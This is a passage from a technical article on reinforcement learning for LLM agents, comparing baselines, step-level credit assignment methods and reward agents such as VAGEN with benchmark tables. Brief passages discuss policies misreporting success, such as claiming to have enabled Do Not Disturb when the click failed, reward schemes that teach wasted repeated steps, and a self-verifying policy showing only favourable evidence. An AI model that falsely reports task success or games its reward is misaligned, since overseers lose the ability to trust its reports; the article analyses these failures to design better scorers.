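At that point the value model has learned which rollouts are better than others, but not how hard each task is, because its ideal prediction at the start of every task is zero, whatever the success rate. It has to learn task difficulty after the switch. Until then its baselines are less accurate, which mostly adds noise because $\lambda$ is close to 1.

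Li2SAO's lead over GRPO may not come entirely from its value model. At step 100, before the value model had influenced the policy, Li2SAO was already 7.4 points ahead on single replies. That part of the lead must come from something else, such as SAO's masking, which this GRPO run lacked, or from chance. The comparison by Hou and colleagues is cleaner in this respect because both methods used the masking.

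Bai and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter models on software tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, LiSAO solved 25.4% and 53.2% of the issues, compared with 24.6% and 52.8% for GRPO, which is four more issues for one model and two more for the other. GSPO, a group method, did slightly better than LiSAO on both models. Li2SAO did best, with 27.2% and 54.2%. Without good preparation, the value model barely improved results on these tasks.

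### When the wait costs more than the network

At the same batch size, a group method and a single-rollout method generate and score equally many rollouts. The value model adds the cost of training a second network, and the group adds the cost of waiting. Bai and colleagues measured the total time for 500 steps on eight GPUs, some of which trained the networks while the others generated rollouts:

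| Method | GPUs for training and for rollouts | Single reply | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 and 4 | 51.5 hours | 48.7 hours |
| GRPO | 2 and 6 | 36.4 hours | 39.6 hours |
| LiSAO | 4 and 4 | 31.8 hours | 35.5 hours |
| Li2SAO | 4 and 4 | 28.9 hours | 33.1 hours |

LiSAO took 13% less time than the faster GRPO setup on single replies and 10% less with Python, even counting the time spent training the value model. On single replies, part of the saving comes from shorter text, because LiSAO's replies stayed short early on while GRPO's grew fastest. With Python, LiSAO was still faster despite writing the longest rollouts by the end, so that saving seems to come from not having to wait. None of these times include value pretraining, and Hou and colleagues don't report how long theirs took.

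A value model is hard to justify for single replies of similar length. Waiting for a group of rollouts to finish takes little time, GRPO learned faster than LiSAO, and a batch average or a stored estimate uses much less memory. The case for a value model is much stronger when rollouts contain many tool calls and some take ten times as long as others. Even then, the developer has to pretrain it or use groups at the start, as Li2SAO does.

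A learned scorer strengthens the case for a value model in two ways. First, the value model can learn the arbitrary offset that a reward model adds to its scores for each kind of task, and apply it to new requests. Second, developers can start the value model from the reward model's weights, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. This isn't possible with a unit test, which has no weights. Starting from the reward model should shorten the cold start, because its weights already encode how it scores responses and the value model only has to learn what the policy is likely to write, but neither Hou and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tried this.

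## Which steps of the rollout should get the credit?

A value model can give every token its own advantage, but baselines that need less compute give one advantage per rollout, which the training code copies to every token the policy wrote. If the policy runs a useful search and then writes a rude email that pulls the rollout's score below the baseline, the search gets the same negative advantage as the email.

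Copying one advantage to every token is crude, but it works for shorter rollouts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems. In one setup for software tasks, agents averaged 131,000 tokens over 64 turns, where a turn is one message from the policy, usually with a tool call. In a rollout that long, one wrong call in turn 3 can cause dozens of correct calls to be penalized too.

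### Why the noise grows with length

With a copied advantage $A$, the update from a rollout of $T$ tokens is

$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t,\qquad S_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The variance of this sum has $T$ variance terms, one for each token, and $T(T-1)/2$ covariance terms, one for each pair of tokens. Jang (2026) uses this in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* to correct his earlier claim that the variance grows with the square of the length. It grows that fast only in the worst case, when the tokens' contributions to the sum tend to vary together. If the contributions are uncorrelated, the variance grows in proportion to the length.

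Variance is a problem even if it grows only in proportion to the number of turns. Suppose the reward is the sum of 64 independent contributions, one from each turn, all with the same variance. Turn 3's own contribution then accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the advantage that turn 3 receives. The rest is noise that averages out over enough rollouts, but the number of rollouts needed rises with the number of turns.

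If the scorer gave a separate reward for each turn's contribution, the update for turn 3 could leave out the contributions of turns 1 and 2, which turn 3 can't have affected. Jang points out that dropping these earlier rewards lowers the variance. In the example, each turn is then credited with an average of 32.5 contributions instead of 64. But developers rarely have separate rewards for each turn, because whether an email is helpful or a program passes its tests depends on the whole result. When the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to drop, so the update is the same either way.

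### Process reward models

A *process reward model* scores the steps inside a rollout. The early ones were trained on human labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), human labellers judged individual steps of mathematical solutions, producing about 800,000 labels according to *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026).

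*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with continued rollouts, in which the policy completes a partial solution several times. If four of eight completions reach the right answer, the last step of the partial solution gets a label of 0.5. Wang and colleagues estimate that such methods need 8 to 10 times as many samples. A process reward model trained on these labels can then score the steps of a single rollout without continuations.

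A human label records whether a step is correct, while a label from a continued rollout estimates how likely the policy is to succeed from that step. A correct step can lower the chance of success if it leads into a calculation that the policy usually gets wrong.

Continued rollouts are also harder to obtain for agents. A model can continue a proof from its text alone, but to continue a software task it also needs the files, running programs and web pages as they were at that step. Zhang warns that feeding the old text back into the model doesn't restore any of these. He also treats scores from process reward models and judges as predictions of a step's effect, not measurements, until someone has checked them against suitable continuations.

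### Adding up scores or taking differences

Suppose a process reward model estimates the chance that the tenant will get a good email. It starts at 0.4 and changes with each step:

| Step | Estimate afterwards | Difference if the email is good | Difference if the email is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the landlord's duties | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2. Opens a page about another country | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
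| 3. Opens the relevant law | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4. Writes the email | 1.0 or 0 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Total | | +0.6 | −0.4 |

These differences are temporal-difference (TD) errors, so they add up to the final reward minus the first estimate of 0.4. Copying that total to all four steps would give each one +0.6 if the final reward is 1, or −0.4 if it is 0. With differences, the step that opens the relevant law gets +0.5 in both cases, and if the email is bad, most of the negative credit goes to the step that writes it.

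Rewarding each step with its raw estimate teaches the policy to waste steps. For the good email, the rewards add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.6. If the policy opens the relevant law a second time, the estimate stays at 0.8 and the total rises to 3.4. Averaging doesn't fix this, because the repeated step still raises the average from 0.65 to 0.68. Rewarding the change in the estimate instead gives the repeated step 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the total stays at 0.6.

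This is an old idea in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add rewards of the form $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ without changing which policy is best, under standard assumptions. They called this *potential-based shaping*. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation $s_t$, here the estimated chance of success, as long as it is zero once the rollout has ended. If $R$ is the final reward, then the rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to

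$$R-\Phi(s_t).$$

The intermediate terms cancel. Since $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on what happened before step $t$, it acts as a baseline, and the expected update stays correct even if the estimates are poor.

That protection holds only if each step also gets credit for all later rewards ($\lambda=1$ in generalised advantage estimation). Giving step 3 only its own +0.5 corresponds to $\lambda=0$, which reduces noise, but errors in the estimates can then bias the update.

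Setlur and colleagues' *Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines a step's process reward as the change the step makes in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. Its *process advantage verifiers* are models trained to predict this change directly.

Taking the difference between the reward model's scores before and after a step also removes the model's arbitrary offset for each task, without requiring other rollouts of that task. If the model scores the unfinished rollout 3.0 before a step and 3.4 after it, both scores include the offset, so it cancels in the difference of 0.4. But an ordinary reward model is trained on finished responses, so its scores for unfinished ones may mean little.

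### Step rewards from two sets of probabilities

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets rewards for single tokens without any labels for steps. It compares two language models. One is a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the other, $\pi_\phi$, learns from the outcomes of rollouts. The reward for a token is

$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

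where $\beta$ sets the scale. A token earns a positive reward if the trained model finds it more likely than the reference model does.

Training makes the sum of these rewards predict the outcome. Suppose a rollout has three turns, and $\pi_\phi$ gives their text 2, 0.5 and 4 times the probability that the reference model does. At $\beta=1$, the turns earn 0.69, −0.69 and 1.39, which add up to 1.39. The sigmoid function turns this sum into a predicted success probability of 0.80. The update then raises the sum a little if the rollout succeeded, or lowers it considerably more if the rollout failed.

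The outcome doesn't show which turn deserved the change. The model can learn to tell turns apart only from many rollouts, where useful turns appear more often in the successful ones. A policy trained with copied advantages has the same problem, but the model can pool what it learns from different tasks.

Wang and colleagues found these token rewards too noisy for long conversations. Rewards for the same token jumped around during training, and high ones landed on words such as "with" and "please". Their method, Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), adds up the rewards within each turn, and the ranking of turns settled much sooner than the ranking of tokens. A normalised version then divides the final reward $R$ among the turns:

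$$\tilde r_k=R\cdot\frac{e^{r_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\eta}}.$$

With $\eta=1$ and $R=1$, the three turns get 0.31, 0.08 and 0.62. A small $\eta$ gives nearly all the reward to the best turn, and a large one divides it evenly. The shares always add up to $R$, so adding idle turns can't raise the total. But the shares are never negative, so a harmful turn in a successful rollout still gets some reward. Only a baseline can turn that reward into a penalty.

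Wang and colleagues tested ITPO on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical advice, with a language model playing the user. A judge model checked the tutoring answers and scored the medical advice, so two of the three tasks had a learned scorer. They report that ITPO did better than outcome-only rewards and PRIME's token rewards, both with a value model and with groups of rollouts.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces another method, iStar, which was called OPRL in an earlier version of the paper. iStar computes one log-ratio for each action, with the previous version of the policy as the reference. A rollout's score is the sum of its log-ratios. Training uses pairs of rollouts of the same task, one good and one bad, and the Bradley–Terry formula that also trains ordinary reward models. To calculate the policy's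 advantage, iStar compares the rollout's outcome with the rest of its group and each action's reward with those of the other actions in the group, then combines the two comparisons.

Adding iStar to a group method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop, the simulated online shop, from 77.4% to 86.5%, while PRIME reached 81.5%. On a visual puzzle game, the rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. These figures are averages over three runs. Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on open-ended social conversations, where GPT-4o graded how well the policy achieved its goals. The score rose by up to 14% when the policy talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. This suggests that step rewards can work without a checkable outcome, although the evidence depends on GPT-4o's grades.

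Unlike differences of estimates, log-ratios have no safeguard against crediting idle turns. An idle turn gets zero credit only if both models assign it the same probability. If successful rollouts happen to contain more double-checking, $\pi_\phi$ may reward double-checking even where it adds nothing.

### Grading each transition with a rubric

All methods that learn from outcomes need some successes, and early in training there may be almost none. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled rollouts of long tasks from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model failed in 96.5% of them, and 85.6% of the groups of rollouts contained no success. Yet people and a strong judge model found a useful signal, such as a valid operation or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts.

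Their method, Transition-wise Rubric Credit Assignment (TRCA), grades what each action changed. Before training, a language model writes a rubric for each type of task, with three kinds of criteria:

- **Evidence:** the action revealed a relevant fact, such as the price of the right product.
- **Execution:** the action completed something that the task requires, such as choosing the size.
- **Invalidity:** the environment could not carry out the action.

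During training, TRCA checks these criteria against the environment's responses without calling a judge model. One part of the reward adds points for each evidence or execution criterion an action meets and subtracts points for invalid actions. The other part adds points only for criteria that no earlier action in the rollout has met. It is a difference of potentials, where the potential is the weighted share of criteria met so far.

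In the experiments, the first part of the reward had a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8. If a criterion is worth 0.25 points, an action that meets it for the first time earns 0.25, and repeating the action earns 0.05. Rewarding only newly met criteria removes the remaining incentive to repeat actions, but it lowered the success rate on household tasks from 92.0% to 88.3%. Undoing earlier progress doesn't reduce the second part of the reward, because a criterion that has been met once continues to count as met.

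Zhang and colleagues compared TRCA with other methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaging over three runs. GiGPO compares actions that different rollouts took in the same situation, and GraphGPO links rollouts into a graph and credits actions according to their position relative to successful endings. The table gives success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
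|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

TRCA scores much higher than GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. It beats GraphGPO by about three points on WebShop, but its lead on ALFWorld is no larger than the variation between runs. On seven question sets that require searching, TRCA averaged 45.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.5% for the next best method.

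Scores from different papers are hard to compare here. With the same 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GiGPO scores 72.8% in this table but 84.1% in the iStar paper, which reports the best validation result of each run. That gap is larger than either new method's lead over GiGPO.

### Is one score for the whole response enough?

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that developers can do without step scores. They assume that every token has an unknown true reward and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards. A token should get credit for its own reward and those that follow. Giving every token the whole response's score also credits it with the rewards of earlier tokens, but these depend only on text that was already there. They act like a baseline and drop out of the average, so the expected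 update is still correct. The paper recommends putting the effort into a better reward model for complete responses.

The argument is right about the average, but the noise remains. In the example with 64 turns, the copied advantage is also correct on average, yet over 98% of its variance comes from other turns. He and colleagues acknowledge that using one rollout to estimate the average over all possible continuations introduces error. They also expect a baseline that changes along the response, as in PPO, to give smoother updates than a single baseline for all tokens.

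Their paper also raises the possibility that step rewards improve training by adding information rather than by dividing credit better. Human step labels and TRCA's rubrics both give the policy information that the final outcome doesn't. A fair test would keep the final reward the same and add as little outside knowledge as possible.

### TRACE, a test with the same final reward

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) comes close to that test. After each tool call, it measures how likely a frozen copy of the policy from before training would be to write the correct answer, given the rollout so far. If a search turns up good evidence, the correct answer becomes more likely. The method needs neither a trained process reward model nor a strong judge.

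Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after $k$ tool calls. TRACE turns it into a remaining gap $d_k$ and rewards each turn for closing part of that gap:

$$d_k=-\bar\ell_k+0.1,\qquad \delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

For a short rollout with three tool calls, this could give:

| Situation | Average log-probability | Remaining gap | Credit for the turn |
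|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.1 | 3.2 | |
| After a search | −1.5 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| After the same search again | −1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| After opening the right page | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.39 |

The last turn gets more credit than the first because it closes three quarters of the remaining gap, while the first closes half. This is true even though the log-probability rises by 1.6 in the first turn and only 1.2 in the last. The repeated search gets no credit, and the credits add up to log(3.2/0.4) = 2.08.

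A search often helps only once the policy opens one of the results, so TRACE averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The three turns then get 0.65, 0.62 and 1.39, before the final outcome is counted. The repeated search now gets nearly as much credit as the original, only because it came before a useful turn. Tao and colleagues accept that the cancellation is no longer exact.

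They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on synthetic questions that require evidence from several documents, with up to 60 tool turns and eight rollouts per question. The final reward was mainly an exact match with the correct answer. The advantage of each token was the usual GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times the turn's credit. The first two columns of the table give accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, and the last two give averages over four benchmarks:

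| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average, 4B | Average, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 36.4% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| GSPO | 29.7% | 39.7% | 28.2% | 33.3% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

GRPO alone accounts for 22.8 points of the 28.4-point rise from 7.2% to 35.6%, and turn credit adds the other 5.6. With the larger model, turn credit adds 6.2 points over GRPO but only 2.9 over GSPO. The controlled comparisons come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance, though TRACE led these methods on all four benchmarks at both sizes.

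Accuracy depends heavily on how the turn credit is set up. On BrowseComp-Plus with the smaller model, crediting changes in the raw log-probability gave 32.4% accuracy, and using the log-ratio gave 35.5%. Sharing credit over too many later turns lowered accuracy to 28.9%, below plain GRPO. The turn credit works as a supplement to the final reward rather than a replacement, and giving it too much weight lowered accuracy to 31.1%.

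This is the best evidence here against the claim that one score is enough in practice. Both methods used the same outcomes, and TRACE's additional signal came from the correct answer, which the checking program already used, and from a copy of the policy. It is equally good evidence that step credit doesn't require an expensive process reward model. Both conclusions apply to tasks with a short known answer. The email to the landlord has no single correct version whose probability TRACE could measure, and Tao and colleagues doubt that the method would transfer directly to large code changes or open-ended requests.

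### Scoring only the tool calls

A simpler option for such tasks is to divide the rollout in two. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) trains the policy only to choose tool calls and leaves the final answer to another model, so a bad answer doesn't lower the reward for a good search. A judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, decides whether the calls gathered everything the task needs, and simple rules subtract points for repeated and faulty calls.

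Tool calls were also easier to judge than final answers. On 925 human-labelled rollouts, a larger Qwen3 model judged the tool calls correctly 74.6% of the time and the final answer 65.3%.

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the share of correct final answers on a public set of Chinese questions rose to 51.6%, from 45.2% when the reward was the judge's view of the final answer. On a company test set, the judge's completeness score was 82.7% with PPO, 82.1% with REINFORCE++ and 76.4% with GRPO. So with a learned scorer, the two methods that don't need a group average did better than GRPO, which does. But the completeness score measures nearly the same thing as the training reward, so the result on the public questions is more convincing.

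### One rollout or a group

Most of these methods can assign credit to the steps of a single rollout, but the published tests usually used a group of rollouts for the separate task of deciding whether that credit was above or below average.

| Method | Can it score the steps of one rollout? | Role of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | Yes, once trained | None in the scoring |
| PRIME's token rewards, ITPO | Yes, after learning from single outcomes | Optional in ITPO, which also works with a value model |
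| iStar | Yes, but it learns from pairs of rollouts of one task | Supplies the pairs and both averages |
| TRCA | Yes | Supplies the averages, from eight rollouts |
| TRACE | Yes | Supplies the average for the final outcome, from eight rollouts |
| GiGPO | No | Supplies other actions from the same situation |

Liu and colleagues keep the group because the actions in a single rollout happen in different situations. Comparing those actions mixes the quality of an action with the difficulty of its situation. For example, opening the relevant law may look better than writing the email only because there was more left to gain at that point.

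Groups don't remove all the noise either, because the later reward of an action also depends on what the policy did next. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces an action's step credit according to how much of the variation in later rewards comes from the action itself. If the action explains a quarter of the variation, it keeps roughly a quarter of its step credit, and the rollout's overall advantage provides most of the training signal. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes step credit and overall advantage separately for each step, but sets the mix by how unlikely the policy's own text was. Both papers report better results than their baselines on ALFWorld and WebShop.

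TRACE would be the easiest of the group-tested methods to convert to single rollouts. It uses the group only to compute the advantage of the final outcome, which a stored record for each question or a value model could provide instead. TRCA would need more work, because it compares each step with steps that other rollouts took in similar situations. Where situations repeat, those steps could come from stored rollouts from earlier updates, which Yao and colleagues use for their Long-Short Term estimator. For a request that comes up only once, ITPO with a value model is the closest to a tested solution.

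## What does a reward agent add to a reward model?

Dividing a reward among the steps of a rollout helps only if the reward is correct, and a reward model, which only reads the rollout, may lack the evidence to score it correctly. Suppose the policy has to send the email to the landlord, not just write it. The rollout ends with a screenshot of the inbox and a message from the policy reporting that it sent the email, but the record would look the same if the email were still a draft. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the rollout doesn't show whether the email was sent, whereas a reward agent can check the sent folder in the mail program.

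Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, call this problem partial state observability. They study policies that operate a computer or phone through its screen, where much of the result can lie in files, settings and background processes that no screenshot shows. A judge that only reads the record can also miss the important screenshot among dozens of irrelevant ones in a long rollout. Their reward agent, VAGEN, reads the record first and acts only if the record doesn't settle the question.

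### One judgment from start to finish

In one example, a user asks the policy to turn on Do Not Disturb on an Ubuntu computer. The policy opens the notification panel, where the switch is off, and clicks the switch. The panel closes, so the next screenshot shows only the desktop. The policy reports success, but the click didn't turn on Do Not Disturb.

VAGEN judges this rollout in five steps:

1. **Summary.** A language model condenses each step of the rollout into one sentence about what the screen showed and what the policy did. It leaves out the policy's plans and opinions, which may be wrong. The verifier, a language model with tools, receives the task, this summary and the final screenshot.
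2. **Verdict without tools, if possible.** The verifier stops here if the evidence is already clear. In this case the final screenshot doesn't show the switch.
3. **Earlier screenshots.** The verifier retrieves two screenshots from the middle of the rollout. One shows the switch off before the click, and the other shows only the desktop.
4. **The live computer.** A current screenshot contains a software-update notification, which Do Not Disturb should have hidden. The verifier opens the wrong menu, presses Escape, and then finds the notification panel, where the switch is still off. It also checks the setting with shell commands.
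5. **Verdict.** The verifier reports failure with high confidence, and the reward is 0.

A judge that relied on the policy's report would have returned a reward of 1, and training would have made such false reports more likely. VAGEN also rates its confidence as low, medium or high, but training uses only the reward of 0 or 1. The rating helps choose among several finished rollouts when the policy is in use.

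### Is checking easier than doing?

A reward agent is only useful if a model can check work that it can't reliably do itself. Cui and colleagues tested this by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 both as the policy, which they call the actor, and as the verifier:

| Benchmark | Tasks the actor completed | Verdicts the verifier got right | Steps per task, actor | Steps per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, desktop tasks | 55.9% | 83.1% | 28.5 | 17.4 |
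| AndroidWorld, phone tasks | 62.1% | 93.1% | 23.6 | 16.5 |

The comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because a verdict has only two possible values. On the desktop tasks, a judge that called every rollout a success would be right 55.9% of the time.

On the other hand, 83.1% understates VAGEN's accuracy, because the benchmark judges success with scripts that reject some valid solutions. One task is to rename a photo after the mountain it shows, and the script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because it accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg". Two researchers rechecked the rollouts that the scripts had rejected and agreed that 34 of them were successes. With these corrections, VAGEN's accuracy is 92.9%, compared with about 65% for calling every rollout a success.

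Cui and colleagues also compared VAGEN with other judges that used the same model. The table uses the corrected labels, and precision is the share of accepted rollouts that actually succeeded. The strong policy is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the weak one is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model that completes 22.4% of the tasks as scored by the scripts.

| Judge | Evidence | Accuracy, strong policy | Precision, strong policy | Accuracy, weak policy | Precision, weak policy |
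|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 73.8% | 85.7% | 79.8% | 68.4% |
| WebRL | Final screenshot, all actions | 79.8% | 91.6% | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots, all actions | 84.7% | 87.7% | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| ProRe | Mostly probes of the live environment | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| VAGEN | Record first, then live environment | 92.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% | 88.5% |

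With the strong policy, WebRL and VAGEN have similar precision, but WebRL rejects 23% of real successes and VAGEN rejects 5%. The precision gap is larger with the weak policy, where nearly a quarter of the rollouts that WebRL and ZeroGUI accept are failures, compared with 11.5% for VAGEN.

Precision tends to be lower for weak policies because they give the judge more failures to accept by mistake. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the judge is right with probability $a$ on successes and failures alike, the precision is

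$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)(1-a)}.$$

Suppose a judge is right 93% of the time on both successes and failures. When the policy's success rate $p$ is 0.5, 93% of the rollouts the judge marks as successful really are, but at $p=0.1$ only 60% are. Accuracy on a benchmark with many successes is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the judge early in training, when successes are rare.

### The price of looking

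Cui and colleagues removed parts of VAGEN to see what each contributed. These tests used the strong policy and the benchmark's uncorrected scripts:

| Judge | Accuracy | Steps | Screenshots read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 77.2% | | 14.1 | 832 |
| ProRe | 80.2% | 25.2 | 24.2 | 1,923 |
| VAGEN | 83.1% | 17.4 | 11.9 | 1,218 |
| VAGEN, no access to earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 21.3 | 18.4 | 1,603 |
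| VAGEN, no access to the live environment | 78.5% | 6.4 | 5.4 | 532 |

Access to the live environment adds 4.6 points to VAGEN's accuracy and nearly triples its number of steps. Most of that gain depends on clicking through the interface, since accuracy falls to 79.4% without it but only to 82.0% without shell and Python commands. Removing the earlier screenshots makes VAGEN less accurate and more expensive, probably because it then has to search the live computer for evidence that the screenshots already contained.

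A reward agent takes about 60% as many steps to reach a verdict as the policy took in the rollout. The computer or simulated phone has to stay as the policy left it until the verdict arrives, so it can't start another task. This delay adds to the wait for the slowest rollout in a group.

### Training with VAGEN's verdicts

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, using one judge at a time as the only source of reward. Every judge improved the policy. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN, 3.8 points more than with ProRe, the next best judge. The benchmark's scripts measured these rates, so the gains can't come just from satisfying the judge used in training. This is good evidence that more accurate verdicts lead to a better policy.

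The training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per task, not single rollouts. VAGEN scores each rollout separately, so the scoring wouldn't need to change for single rollouts, but the choice of baseline would affect how many verdicts are needed. One pass over 6,000 tasks takes 96,000 verdicts with groups of 16 and 6,000 with single rollouts. Single-stream Policy Optimization would need another 48,000 beforehand for its eight initial attempts at each task. A batch average or a value model can use the verdicts already collected for training, which matters more when each verdict is expensive. A batch average also works better with VAGEN than with a typical scalar reward model, because a reward of 0 or 1 has the same meaning for every task.

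### Search and code for written answers

Written answers have no computer to inspect, but they do contain facts to look up and instructions to check. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, an earlier paper with the same main title, built RewardAgent, which adds such checks to an ordinary reward model's score:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\,r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_{i\in A_x}w_i\,a_i(x,y).$$

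$r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference score, $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that a language model selects for task $x$. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

One check measures how well an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. It extracts each requirement, writes a Python test for it, runs the tests and returns the share the answer passes. Suppose the tenant wants an email of under 100 words that mentions the date. An email with a preference score of 0.7 that fails both tests gets 0.7 + 0 = 0.7, while one with a preference score of 0.6 that passes one test gets 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

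RewardAgent's other check is for factual accuracy, and it needs two answers. It finds the claims on which the answers differ, gathers evidence about them from a search engine or the model's own knowledge, and scores both answers. Checking only the differences takes far fewer searches than checking every claim, but it makes the check unsuitable for scoring a single rollout.

Selecting checks by task also creates a new reward offset between tasks, because a response to a task with two checks can score up to 2 points more than a response to a task with none, regardless of writing quality.

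With GPT-4o mini running the checks, RewardAgent picked the better of two answers 72.5% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the preference model alone. Searching the web instead of relying on GPT-4o mini's own knowledge lowered the average to 70.3%. Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results could explain the drop.

Peng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning because they considered it too expensive. Instead, they used RewardAgent to choose the best of 32 answers, and to select pairs of good and bad answers for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without computing advantages. For DPO, RewardAgent ran on small open models. When the preference model selected the pairs from the policy's own answers, the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 54.8% to 51.6%. When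 RewardAgent selected them, accuracy rose to 55.3%.

The reward agent in *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) always compares two answers. It searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature as many times as it needs, up to a limit, and then picks the better answer. Hu and colleagues created about 27,000 training pairs by having a language model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without. They trained the agent with GRPO to prefer the answer written with the document.

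The reward used to train OpenReward strongly affected how much it searched. When rewarded only for correct verdicts, OpenReward stopped searching and guessed. When rewarded for correct tool choices regardless of the verdict, it searched far too much. The final version rewards correct tool choices only if the verdict is also correct.

On new pairs made in the same way as its training pairs, OpenReward was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a model trained on the same pairs without search. This test favors search, because one answer in each pair came from the kind of document its tools retrieve. On two benchmarks from other sources, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for RRM-7B, which doesn't search. Like RewardAgent, OpenReward has selected training pairs for DPO but has not scored rollouts during reinforcement learning.

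Agent-RRM has a similar name but takes no actions, so it is a generative reward model and not a reward agent. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained it to read one rollout and write an analysis, a critique and a score from 0 to 1. They used it to train Qwen3-8B on tasks with tools, and added 0.3 times its score to a reward for a correct final answer:

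| Training | GAIA, general assistant tasks | WebWalkerQA, web navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| With Agent-RRM's score | 36.9% | 45.3% |
| With its score and critique | 43.7% | 46.2% |

In the last version, the policy attempts the task, reads the critique and tries again, and GRPO compares all the attempts as one group. At test time, the policy works without critiques. On GAIA, the critique contributed more than the score. This may be because the critique specifies what to change, but some of the gain could also come from the additional attempts.

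| Scorer | Tools | Can it score one rollout alone? | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | Screenshots, shell, Python, mouse and keyboard | Yes | GRPO, 16 rollouts per task |
| RewardAgent | Web search (optional), Python | Only for instructions and preference | DPO |
| OpenReward | Three search engines | No | DPO |
| Agent-RRM | None | Yes | GRPO, added to an answer check |

None of these four scorers has trained a policy on single rollouts.

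All four also stay fixed while the policy trains. SmartSnap, which Cui and colleagues describe briefly, instead trains one model to carry out tasks and verify them. Such a policy could learn to open the sent folder before it finishes, so that a separate agent wouldn't have to, but it could also learn to show only favourable evidence. Cui and colleagues left SmartSnap out of their comparison because its verifier can't simply be attached to another policy. Joint training would also make stored baselines outdated, as with DeepSeek-V4's self-scoring policy.

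### Mistakes that tools don't fix

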